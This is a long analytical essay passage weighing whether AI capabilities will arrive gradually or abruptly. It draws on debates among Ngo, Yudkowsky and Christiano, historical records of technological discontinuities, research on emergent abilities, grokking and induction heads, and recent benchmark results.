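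A comment on the essay, headed *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, answers that developers do not have to be cleverer than evolution, because they judge each system by its usefulness and evolution never selected apes for usefulness. Ngo's essay suggests a difficulty with this answer. Developers often cannot train directly for what they want, so they train on something easy to measure and hope that wider skills follow. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, and its other abilities were by-products. A by-product can improve abruptly, as culture did in our ancestors. However, companies still compare finished systems by usefulness, which gives them a reason to release and improve a weak version of any valuable by-product.

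### Whether culture has its own threshold

The cultural explanation still leaves a threshold to explain, since only humans developed a culture that accumulates so much. Ngo considers three possible reasons and estimates the chance that each is the main one. Advanced cultural skills may be of little use to animals without strong memory, reasoning and social skills (40%). Evolution may have failed to select for cultural skills even though they would have been useful (45%). Or they may be too complex to evolve without those other abilities (15%). The first and third reasons would support the idea that an important skill can appear, or become valuable, quite suddenly once others are good enough.

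Small improvements in copying could have large effects on a culture. Ngo cites research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland in which raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles how long the skill survives. Suppose that each generation of a culture invents one new skill and passes on each old one with probability p. The number of skills then levels off at 1/(1 − p). The same formula applies to a chain reaction that dies out. Raising p from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the number of skills from ten to twenty.

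In this simple model, a small gain in memory or attention can multiply what a group knows without a sharp change in any one brain. As with the other uses of the formula, anyone who counted the skills would foresee the rise. The rise would be more abrupt if a larger stock of knowledge also improved copying, for instance through better teaching. Key describes several such feedback loops between tools, language and the brain, but in our ancestors they operated over hundreds of thousands of years.

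### AI starts with human knowledge

Our ancestors had to build up their knowledge while they were evolving the ability to absorb it. Being a good learner brought little advantage when there was little to learn, and it took good learners to build up more knowledge. AI developers never faced this problem, because people had already written down an enormous amount. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science need not be thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

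In 2020, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* described one way human knowledge could still cause a jump in AI progress. Somebody might suddenly build an AI with human-like comprehension, which could then read every existing book. Instead, language models' comprehension improved over several generations, and people used the weaker versions along the way.

In a written conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo made a similar argument (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He thought culture was a sharp threshold for humans partly because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from, whereas AI can learn it from humans. People can also do whatever an AI system cannot, so a system can be valuable despite gaps that would kill a wild animal.

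Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill the gaps, but he expected this to keep AI's economic effects small until AI no longer needed people. He also thought it was a mistake to treat culture as a one-time oddity of human history, and argued that AI's history would contain "some weird thresholds" too. This is a reasonable general caution, but it leaves open where a threshold lies and how sharp it would be. If the lesson is only that such thresholds exist, the chimpanzee comparison no longer supports the prediction that making AI three or four times larger will transform it.

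He did name one difference that could make AI improve faster than humans did. People cannot enlarge their brains or join them together, whereas developers can run more and more of an AI system. Software also copies perfectly. In the copying model, perfect reliability removes the limit on how much a group can know, so AI systems that kept and shared what they learned could accumulate knowledge far faster than any human culture. Language models that cannot keep learning after training do not yet do this by themselves, although people can save the models' results and use them to train later models. Giving models this ability would resemble the start of cumulative culture more closely than enlarging them would.

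## The record of past technologies

Christiano expects AI to develop like other technologies and not like the human brain, because inventors, unlike evolution, are trying to make something useful and usually have competitors. A poor version of something is generally easier to build than a good one. If the thing is valuable, many people will be working on it, so somebody will build the poor version first, and customers will already be using it when the good one arrives.

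### The slightly worse version

In his 2018 essay, Christiano applied this reasoning to investment. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. The owners would have made enormous profits during those six months.

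He answered other arguments for a jump in much the same way. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and that AI that businesses take a moderate time to adopt will come before AI they can adopt almost instantly. He also expects that people will be adding only a little to a process's output by the time they drop out of it altogether, so their departure will not suddenly remove a bottleneck. This last claim is the least secure, because people who do only 1% of the work can still account for most of the time it takes.

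The argument assumes that making something valuable nearly always takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do that work. Christiano named both assumptions in a 2021 discussion with Ngo and colleagues, and he was slightly less sure of the second.

He based his forecast that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year on the same reasoning. The forecast allows for successive doublings that take 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 years, but not for a jump straight from a 24-year doubling to a six-month one.

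World output may have accelerated abruptly before. Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' historical research, looked for cases where output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found a precedent around 9000 BC, near the beginning of farming. The three centuries after 1300 almost qualify, but an earlier doubling rules them out. Estimates of output that far back are very rough, so these cases are weak evidence.

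Yudkowsky disputed that a slightly worse technology has a slightly smaller effect. In a debate with Christiano about the essay, he asked where to find the cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also thought most inventions run into regulation before they can affect world output. Christiano replied that if an AI could end the world out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky expected regulation to prevent most of those as well, which makes his view hard to test on commercial products.

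### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for inventions that might have caused a jump in progress. The researchers drew on their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered bounties. For each invention, they chose measures with usable data and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate any jump equalled.

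Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten or more years' progress, and 15 had one of a hundred or more. In 12 trends (32%), a jump of a hundred years or more was also robust, meaning that it clearly departed from an established trend. The researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these shares as rough upper limits for technology in general.

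Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that caused the large, robust jumps:

| Year | Event | Measure that jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
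| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
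| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The compound YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

How rare such jumps are depends on how they are measured. On average, a trend had one about every thousand years. But about 1.4% of new data points were jumps, and they accounted for 14% of all progress.

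If a measure of AI ability set a new record every month for three years, the yearly rate would imply about a 0.3% chance of at least one jump in that time. If each of the 36 records instead had an independent 1.4% chance of being a jump, the chance would be about 40%. Neither figure is a usable forecast, because AI moves so fast that a century of progress at the old rate would be an absurdly large gain. But anyone who argues that jumps are rare has to specify whether they mean per year or per advance.

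### Where the jumps came from

Many of the jumps were in measures that mattered little to buyers. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship would be a good idea. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells to a height of 25 miles, but was accurate enough only to hit targets the size of a city.

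Grace reports that 16 measures of product features, such as a ship's size, had on average 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. The three measures closest to overall value, such as the cost-effectiveness of explosives, had none. Three measures is a small sample, and value is hard to measure, but this is what one would expect if progress is smoother on the things people pay for.

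AI Impacts explains how a technology's performance can jump without a similar jump in value for money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers whose bullets reached only 100 metres per second would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would hardly change.

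The jump in speed that came with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic had a different cause, one closer to the question about AI. The earliest aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Over the next sixteen years, aeroplanes became faster while their range grew. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, because all of those gains in speed entered the ocean record at once.

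Ocean records alone would have given no warning of this jump in speed, but people who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen it coming. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, while the fastest earlier aircraft in AI Impacts' data reached 288 knots. The first missile to succeed therefore had to beat the record by a factor of about 24, and Grace thinks that people watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this too.

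Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, improved with less warning. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a material that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and in 1987 a related one did so above 90 kelvin. The slightly worse version came first, as Christiano would expect, but only by about a year.

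Progress in superconductors was also much faster after the jump, at 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. She checked this only quickly, but it suggests that people who see a jump should also prepare for faster progress.

### Technologies that begin from zero

AI Impacts' counts leave out measures that start at zero, such as the number of general AI systems. But the first of a kind can also raise more interesting measures from zero. Before the first roller coaster, the most joy anybody had got from one was zero. The first roller coaster raised that to some positive amount, which nobody could have predicted from past trends in roller coasters.

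According to the "starting high" argument, AGI may likewise begin at a high level on measures that matter. A fully developed AGI would far exceed anything available now, so even a minimal one might be very powerful. Or AGI might not be able to exist in a poor but working form, just as half a word processor is not a useful early version of a whole one.

AI Impacts replies that people would already have been improving some broader measure, such as profit, by other means. An important new ability would appear as an ordinary, countable jump in that measure, and such jumps are rare. It also found no sign that technologies that later become very important begin with larger jumps. Humans are general intelligences that presumably fall well short of the best possible, so limited forms of general intelligence can exist.

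The transatlantic telegraph is a useful test of this reply. Nobody had sent a message under the Atlantic before 1858, but ships had carried letters across it, so the broader measure already existed. On that measure, the first cable was a jump of over 2,000 years' worth of progress. AI Impacts is therefore right about where an important jump would appear, but the reply does not rule one out.

A technology can start very high on one measure and low on nearly all the others. The first transatlantic cable carried short messages faster than a ship, but it was poor in most other respects. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working one took another eight years.

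The "uneven skills" argument gives another reason to expect a jump. To replace a person at a job, a system has to be good enough at every part of the job. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, its other skills may be far above human level. For example, a car that can safely drive itself everywhere may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when such cars spread. If AGI arrives when the last weak skill reaches human level, it could be superhuman at many other things from the start.

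AI Impacts gives two reasons to doubt that uneven skills would lead to a large jump. First, new kinds of system often replace old ones, so history should contain more large jumps if uneven skills commonly caused them. Second, a new technology can usually help people before it replaces them. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so driverless cars will not bring a jump in navigation. AI Impacts concedes that people cannot use every machine skill this way, since a computer's speed is of little use while a human still does the steering.

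AI Impacts wrote these answers before it had finished its historical study, and the Atlantic flight weakens both. Aeroplanes had the speed but lacked the range, and there was no way to give ships the same speed. Pilots could cross in stages, but the first such crossing, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's, took more than ten days, longer than a fast ship needed. Language models resemble the navigation computer more than the aeroplane, because people already use their strengths and make up for their weaknesses. A jump caused by uneven skills would be most likely in work where a human partner slows the system down too much to be worth having.

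### The aeroplane and the atomic bomb

In the 2021 debates, Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers had built prototypes before the Flyer, but that these "weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". Christiano answered a week later that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important. By then many people were improving aeroplanes, and progress looked like that of an industry. Airspeed records support Christiano on speed, since AI Impacts found no jump of ten or more years' progress in them between 1903 and 1956. Powered flight began abruptly, as Yudkowsky said, but it took years of improvement to become important.

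The atomic bomb is harder to reconcile with the gradual view, and Christiano regarded it as close to the most extreme case in history. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. An early atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of the same weight of TNT. The United States used the bomb on two cities within a month of the first test, so there was no long period in which a weak version was in use.

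Grace lists several features that might explain the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. Spending rose steeply, reaching about $23 billion in 2018 dollars for the Manhattan Project. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so a much smaller bomb of the same kind would not have worked.

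Even the atomic bomb looks less abrupt when measured by destruction per dollar. AI Impacts found no clear gain on that measure, though its evidence was weak. Christiano thought that atomic weapons would have become significantly better value after a few more years and tens of billions of dollars more. Yudkowsky objected that somebody could always find a graph on which the bomb looked like business as usual. His objection is fair, because a government under attack has to consider what one bomb can do to a city, whatever the programme cost.

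Christiano attributes much of the variation between technologies to how crowded each field is. He thinks few people worked on aeroplanes because early ones were worth little, which left room for the Wright brothers to get ahead. He says the same of computer Go, where a single programmer had written most of one leading program before DeepMind put a large team on the problem. He first estimated that AlphaZero was five or six years ahead of the trend, then raised this to about ten during the same conversation. He expects fewer jumps in AI as more people and money enter the field.

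A defender of the theory that jumps come from uncrowded fields can explain almost any past jump by defining the field narrowly enough. The atomic bomb fits the theory if its field is nuclear explosives, which was new, but not if its field is weapons, which was among the best-funded fields of the war. Aeroplanes were a small field, but flight as a whole also included balloons and airships. AI as a whole is now extremely crowded, but far fewer people have worked on the brain-like algorithms from which Byrnes expects a breakthrough.

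### What a base rate can settle

Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs find industries that have them. Christiano denied that anyone had picked the examples to fit, and asked Yudkowsky to name a technology other than nuclear weapons that had the kind of sudden effect Yudkowsky expected from AI. AI Impacts' method supports Christiano's denial, because its researchers were searching for jumps.

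But whether progress looks smooth can depend on hindsight. The *Great Eastern* was a 400-year jump if one expects ships to grow along a straight line or an exponential curve. A hyperbola fits the sizes of British warships better, and the jump is only 11 or 13 years if one expects that curve to continue. The same hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Instead, about forty years passed before anybody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* on many measures.

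When Christiano and colleagues discussed base rates, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that if one technology in twenty had a sudden and very large effect, one should start by giving AGI a 5% chance of the same and then adjust as one learns more. He compared this to judging a claim that a woman named Alice keeps a fake skeleton in her home. People who know nothing about her should doubt the claim, but they should doubt it much less if they learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

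Rob Bensinger, who was closer to Yudkowsky's view, thought that we can learn almost nothing about AGI from the first steam engine and the first telescope. He made the comparison with a person who walks into a bookshop and does not worry that most shops sell no books. He also imagined a person in 1800 who learns that entirely new physics will let people destroy a city with one bomb. He thought that person should think about physics to judge whether the bomb might also destroy the Earth, because the sizes of past boats and buildings would be no help.

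Shah agreed that entirely new physics would be a reason to move away from 5%. He saw nothing comparable in AI, because he did not think the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network. Ngo thought that history might help even if intelligence has little in common with steam engines. It could show that great leaps of insight are rare, which would mean that AGI is more likely to come without one than with one. It could also show that people usually exaggerate how different a new technology is from older ones.

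Yudkowsky's disagreement with the base rate was narrower than it first appeared. He said he expected AGI to differ from coal, nuclear weapons and biological engineering, and he placed it in a class with natural selection and humans. Someone who already accepts that classification has good reason to ignore the record of technologies such as bridges and ships. The bookshop comparison does not help anyone else, because it assumes that AGI belongs in that class, which they have yet to decide.

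A low starting estimate can also change quickly. A 5% chance that AGI arrives suddenly is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence ten times as likely if AGI arrives suddenly as if it arrives gradually would raise those odds to 10 to 19, or a chance of about 34%. The success of language models is evidence for gradual arrival, because they gained broad abilities largely from more data and computing power, without anything like new physics. It is much weaker evidence about a new paradigm, which might be as different from language models as fission was from gunpowder.

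## Experiments on sudden abilities in trained networks

Experiments on neural networks give more direct evidence about AI than the history of bridges and telegraph cables does. Researchers can train the same network hundreds of times, save copies during training, and check whether each ability appears gradually or suddenly.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

As language models get larger, their average error in predicting text falls along a smooth, predictable curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores on particular tasks did not follow such a curve. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On such a task, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some model size and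 then rises well above it.

GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Google's LaMDA models improved only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also worked only in large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

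Scores that stay flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale without a new design or training objective. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same basic kind, later passed the test with 540 billion parameters.

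### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer consists of several tokens (word pieces), that the model gets each one right with the same probability, and that the scorer accepts only a perfect answer. If errors are independent,

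share of fully correct answers = (accuracy per token)^(number of tokens)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row to the last, while the number of perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic results roughly followed this pattern.

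"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by how many tokens needed correcting, and the jumps disappeared, although the answers were the same. It then tested the models on many more problems and found that even the smallest sometimes got an answer exactly right, more often than chance would allow. A short test can easily miss this. If a model gets one answer in a thousand right, a test of 100 questions will show no successes about nine times out of ten.

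Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under a rule that accounts for the probability the model gave to the right answer. The team also created jumps in image-recognition networks by counting a network as successful only if it classified several images in a row correctly.

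Gaps between model sizes add to the problem. In early 2023, outsiders could use four GPT-3 models, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. An ability that developed gradually between the last two sizes would look like a jump to them, because they had no model in between to test.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring without partial credit can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that small models improved at predicting the correct answer while their scores were still close to chance. They thought hidden improvement did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose among a few options. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such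 abilities.

Whether to give partial credit depends on what the score is for. A researcher predicting the next model's performance should count the wrong tokens. But a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, a program with one wrong token may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For people who need fully correct answers, the relevant change is the rise from 11% to 82%. The critique therefore supports the view that underlying ability rises gradually, but usefulness can still rise steeply. It also means that people could often predict the steep rise if they knew the accuracy per token and the length of the answer.

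### Jumps that remain under gradual scoring

Some jumps do not depend on the scoring rule. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of partly trained copies of language models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. The researchers measured the probability that each copy gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any amount. This probability stayed flat until the copy's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then began to rise.

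*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing how the task is scored cannot remove that threshold. But the limit applies to the computation a model does before writing each token, and a model can spread a longer calculation over many tokens by writing down its steps. Wei and colleagues cite models with only 40 million parameters that did better at eight-digit addition after learning to do this.

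### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described "grokking", in which a network generalises suddenly, long after it has learned its training examples. The standard example is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. A small network trained on some of the possible sums soon answers all of those correctly, but does hardly better than chance on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest shows no visible progress during a long period of further training, then rises sharply.

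*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, explains what happens during the long wait before accuracy jumps. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the trigonometric method that the trained network uses, then measured how far it had developed in each saved copy of the network. The method had grown gradually throughout the period when nothing seemed to be happening, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped when the general method was complete and training removed the memorised answers.

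One explanation is that the training procedure penalises large parameters, and the general method works with smaller parameters than memorisation does. Researchers used this theory to predict that a network could lose the general method after learning it, under some conditions, and experiments confirmed the prediction.

Ruthenis expects general intelligence to develop unnoticed inside a system and later take control of its behaviour. Grokking resembles this process and shows that such a hidden build-up can happen, but the evidence covers only a single rule of arithmetic. The experiments also differ from language model training in dataset size and in how often examples are repeated. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to large models.

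### Induction heads

Induction heads are a more important case because they form in language models trained on ordinary text. A transformer contains many attention heads, which each select the earlier tokens to use when the model predicts the next one. Suppose a text contains the sequence A B C and later repeats A B. A model with induction heads can find what followed A B the first time and predict C. This is a simple form of in-context learning, which means using information in the current text without further training.

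Catherine Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by comparing a model's error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra text. Barez and colleagues recount that this difference changed abruptly after the models had trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in the same period that the induction heads formed. The models' overall error showed only a small bump.

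To test whether the heads caused the change, Olsson's team altered the network's design. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer to pass on what the preceding token was, so a network with only one layer normally cannot form induction heads. When the researchers built the earlier head's function into the design, one-layer networks acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and deeper networks acquired it earlier. So a network could have almost everything it needed for an important skill and gain that skill once researchers added the missing part.

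Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually began to behave like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement. A sudden change in a score therefore does not prove that any one component changed suddenly.

### A smooth curve made of sudden skills

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain how a network's overall error can fall smoothly even if skills such as copying arrive suddenly. In this model, predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, and a network learns each one abruptly. Some skills are useful all the time and others only rarely, and the network learns them at different times, so the many small drops in error add up to a smooth curve.

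Suppose, for illustration, that a network learns its skills in order of how often text requires them, and that the share of the total error that each skill removes is proportional to 1/k², where k is the skill's place in the order. The results are:

| Skills learned | Error remaining | Share of the original error removed by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |

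After the first few skills, the remaining error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of skills learned, so doubling that number roughly halves the error. The error curve looks smooth, although the network learned each skill in a single jump.

The hundredth skill hardly affects the average, but how often a skill helps to predict text has little to do with how valuable or dangerous it is. Few documents require the ability to find a flaw in a bank's software, for instance. A smooth average is therefore good evidence about average ability, but it doesn't rule out the sudden arrival of one important skill.

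Some direct evidence supports the quantization model. Michaud's team found that continuing a numbered list is a discrete skill in Pythia, a set of language models released for research. Barez and colleagues describe a newer method that groups training examples by how a model's error on them changes during training. Some of the groups match concepts that the model learned abruptly while its overall error curve showed nothing unusual.

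### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied how such skills emerge in the Pythia models. They examined five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size that differed in their random starting values. They had copies of each model saved at up to 154 points during training. They looked for four simple skills: copying a string, repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a pattern, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

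In each case, the probability that a model assigned to the correct next token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between consecutive saved copies. After the earliest stage of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps out of 143,000, so the rise took less than 1% of the training run. Probability can rise by any amount, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain this result.

The timing depended partly on luck. Models of the same size learned the copying task at very different points, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

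To find out what the models had been missing, the researchers took the copy saved just before a skill appeared and made some of its attention heads look at the same tokens as in the copy saved just after. When they did this with the 16 heads that had the most effect, the earlier copy gained most of the later one's ability. Changing a single head was not enough. Copying, for example, needed both a head that looked at the previous token and a head that found the earlier occurrence of the current token.

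This is good evidence that attention was limiting the models at that point in training. A much younger model might not gain the skill in the same way, because the two copies were close together in training and the skill may also depend on much else that the earlier copy had already learned.

The models also became able to solve different examples of the same task at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually than the score on any one of them. Baherwani and colleagues therefore studied one example at a time. In the 410-million-parameter models, any two examples of copying shared on average only six of their 16 most important heads, though this was far more than chance would produce.

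The team built artificial tasks with known solutions to see why these patterns are hard to learn. In one, a network received 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The network's error stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps as it learned, one output at a time, which input bits mattered. When the researchers steered its attention toward the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

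The arithmetic of this task explains much of the suddenness. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits still guesses no better than chance, so it gets no reward for being nearly right. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With eight relevant bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps by itself, but needed fewer than 1,000 with help. With 32 input bits, it failed at nearly every version except those in which each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. A slightly worse solution to such a task is useless, whereas Christiano expects slightly worse versions of most technologies to be useful.

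In the other task, the network had to predict rows of coloured cells that change according to their neighbours, as in Rule 110. With longer rows, it trained for longer before learning anything, and with 512 cells it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When its attention was steered to the right places, it started learning after about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

The MLP-Mixer network design learned the task with the bits about ten times as efficiently as a transformer but did worse on the task with the coloured cells. The other alternatives the researchers tried did worse than transformers on both tasks. A new design can make a hard skill easy to learn, which is relevant to Byrnes's argument, but MLP-Mixer's advantage was limited to one artificial task.

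Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated skills. GPT-3 was already more than 400 times the size of their largest model.

### The part played by chance

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied the effect of luck with many more repetitions. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had mostly failed. The two groups were still distinct when answers received partial credit.

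No network with fewer than three layers succeeded. Above that minimum, the share of successful networks grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at some larger size. The ability was therefore possible, though rare, in networks smaller than those where the jump appeared.

Large models are so expensive that developers seldom train the same one many times. Suppose that the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. Somebody who trained hundreds of models at each size would see the share that learned the skill rise steadily. A developer who trained only one at each size might see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the third size had crossed a threshold.

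The team found similar groups in a real language model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. They randomly reset part of the model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models could not answer in the required form. At 10% the models split into two groups, and above 20% all of them gave valid answers. The groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. The jumps on MMLU in other studies may also come partly from learning the format, which would be much less remarkable than suddenly acquiring knowledge of 57 subjects.

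*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, November 2025) reports that very small models also change abruptly. Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare, one character at a time, and repeated the experiment five times. For more than 200 rounds of training, it produced mostly fragments. Then the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of its misspelled words peaked and fell sharply. It began writing "you" instead of the fragments "y" and "yo". The change was not visible in the usual curve of prediction error.

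Hong and Hong's evidence for a sharp transition is weaker than the Pythia study's. They place the change at rounds 230 to 250, but they describe the model at round 300 as still approaching it, and its vocabulary of correct words grew quickly until about round 400. Their measures also count a word as correct only if every letter is right, so steady progress on single letters could produce part of the apparent jump.

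### From single skills to general intelligence

These experiments show that a network can acquire a skill within a small fraction of its training. No network in them suddenly acquired general intelligence, or even many unrelated skills. For that to happen, a network would have to acquire many skills at once, or acquire one skill that the others depend on.

Skills do not usually seem to arrive together. The abilities that Wei and colleagues list for models given a few examples of a task appeared at very different scales, from about 10²² to 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, a roughly two hundredfold range. In the Pythia models, chance affected when even a single skill appeared. Some attention heads do specialise in the same short period, but the known cases involve basic language processing.

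In-context learning is the best example of a skill that others depend on. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes Lu and colleagues' view that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, many of the abilities on Wei's list share a foundation, part of which appears abruptly.

Induction heads form early in training, even in small models, and those models remain weak. The benefits of induction heads came over several years, as developers built models with more knowledge and better use of context. A basic ability has little effect when it arrives before the abilities it supports. The effect would be more sudden if it arrived last, in a system that already had nearly everything else, as some people expect of continual learning. The experiments with attention heads show that supplying a last part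 can suddenly improve one skill, but nobody has tested this for general intelligence.

General ability could also rise steeply without either condition. Suppose that the skills needed for human work arrive one by one at a steady rate, and that each job needs a random selection of them. A system can then do the following shares of jobs:

| Skills in place | Jobs that need 2 skills | Jobs that need 10 skills | Jobs that need 50 skills |
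|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 11% | Almost none |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 96% | 82% | 36% |

The middle column repeats the figures for ten-token answers because the arithmetic is the same. Someone who tested the system only on the most complex jobs would think it had become capable almost overnight, even though tests on simpler jobs would have shown it improving for a long time.

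## What measured AI progress shows

Developers seldom train their largest models more than once, so researchers can only find out whether abilities jump in these models by comparing the ones that companies have built. The comparison requires a measure that works for both weak and strong models.

A single test rarely tracks AI progress for long. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% as recently as early 2026. GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The test distinguished between models for less than a year, because it was too hard for nearly all earlier models and is now nearly too easy.

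### One scale from many tests

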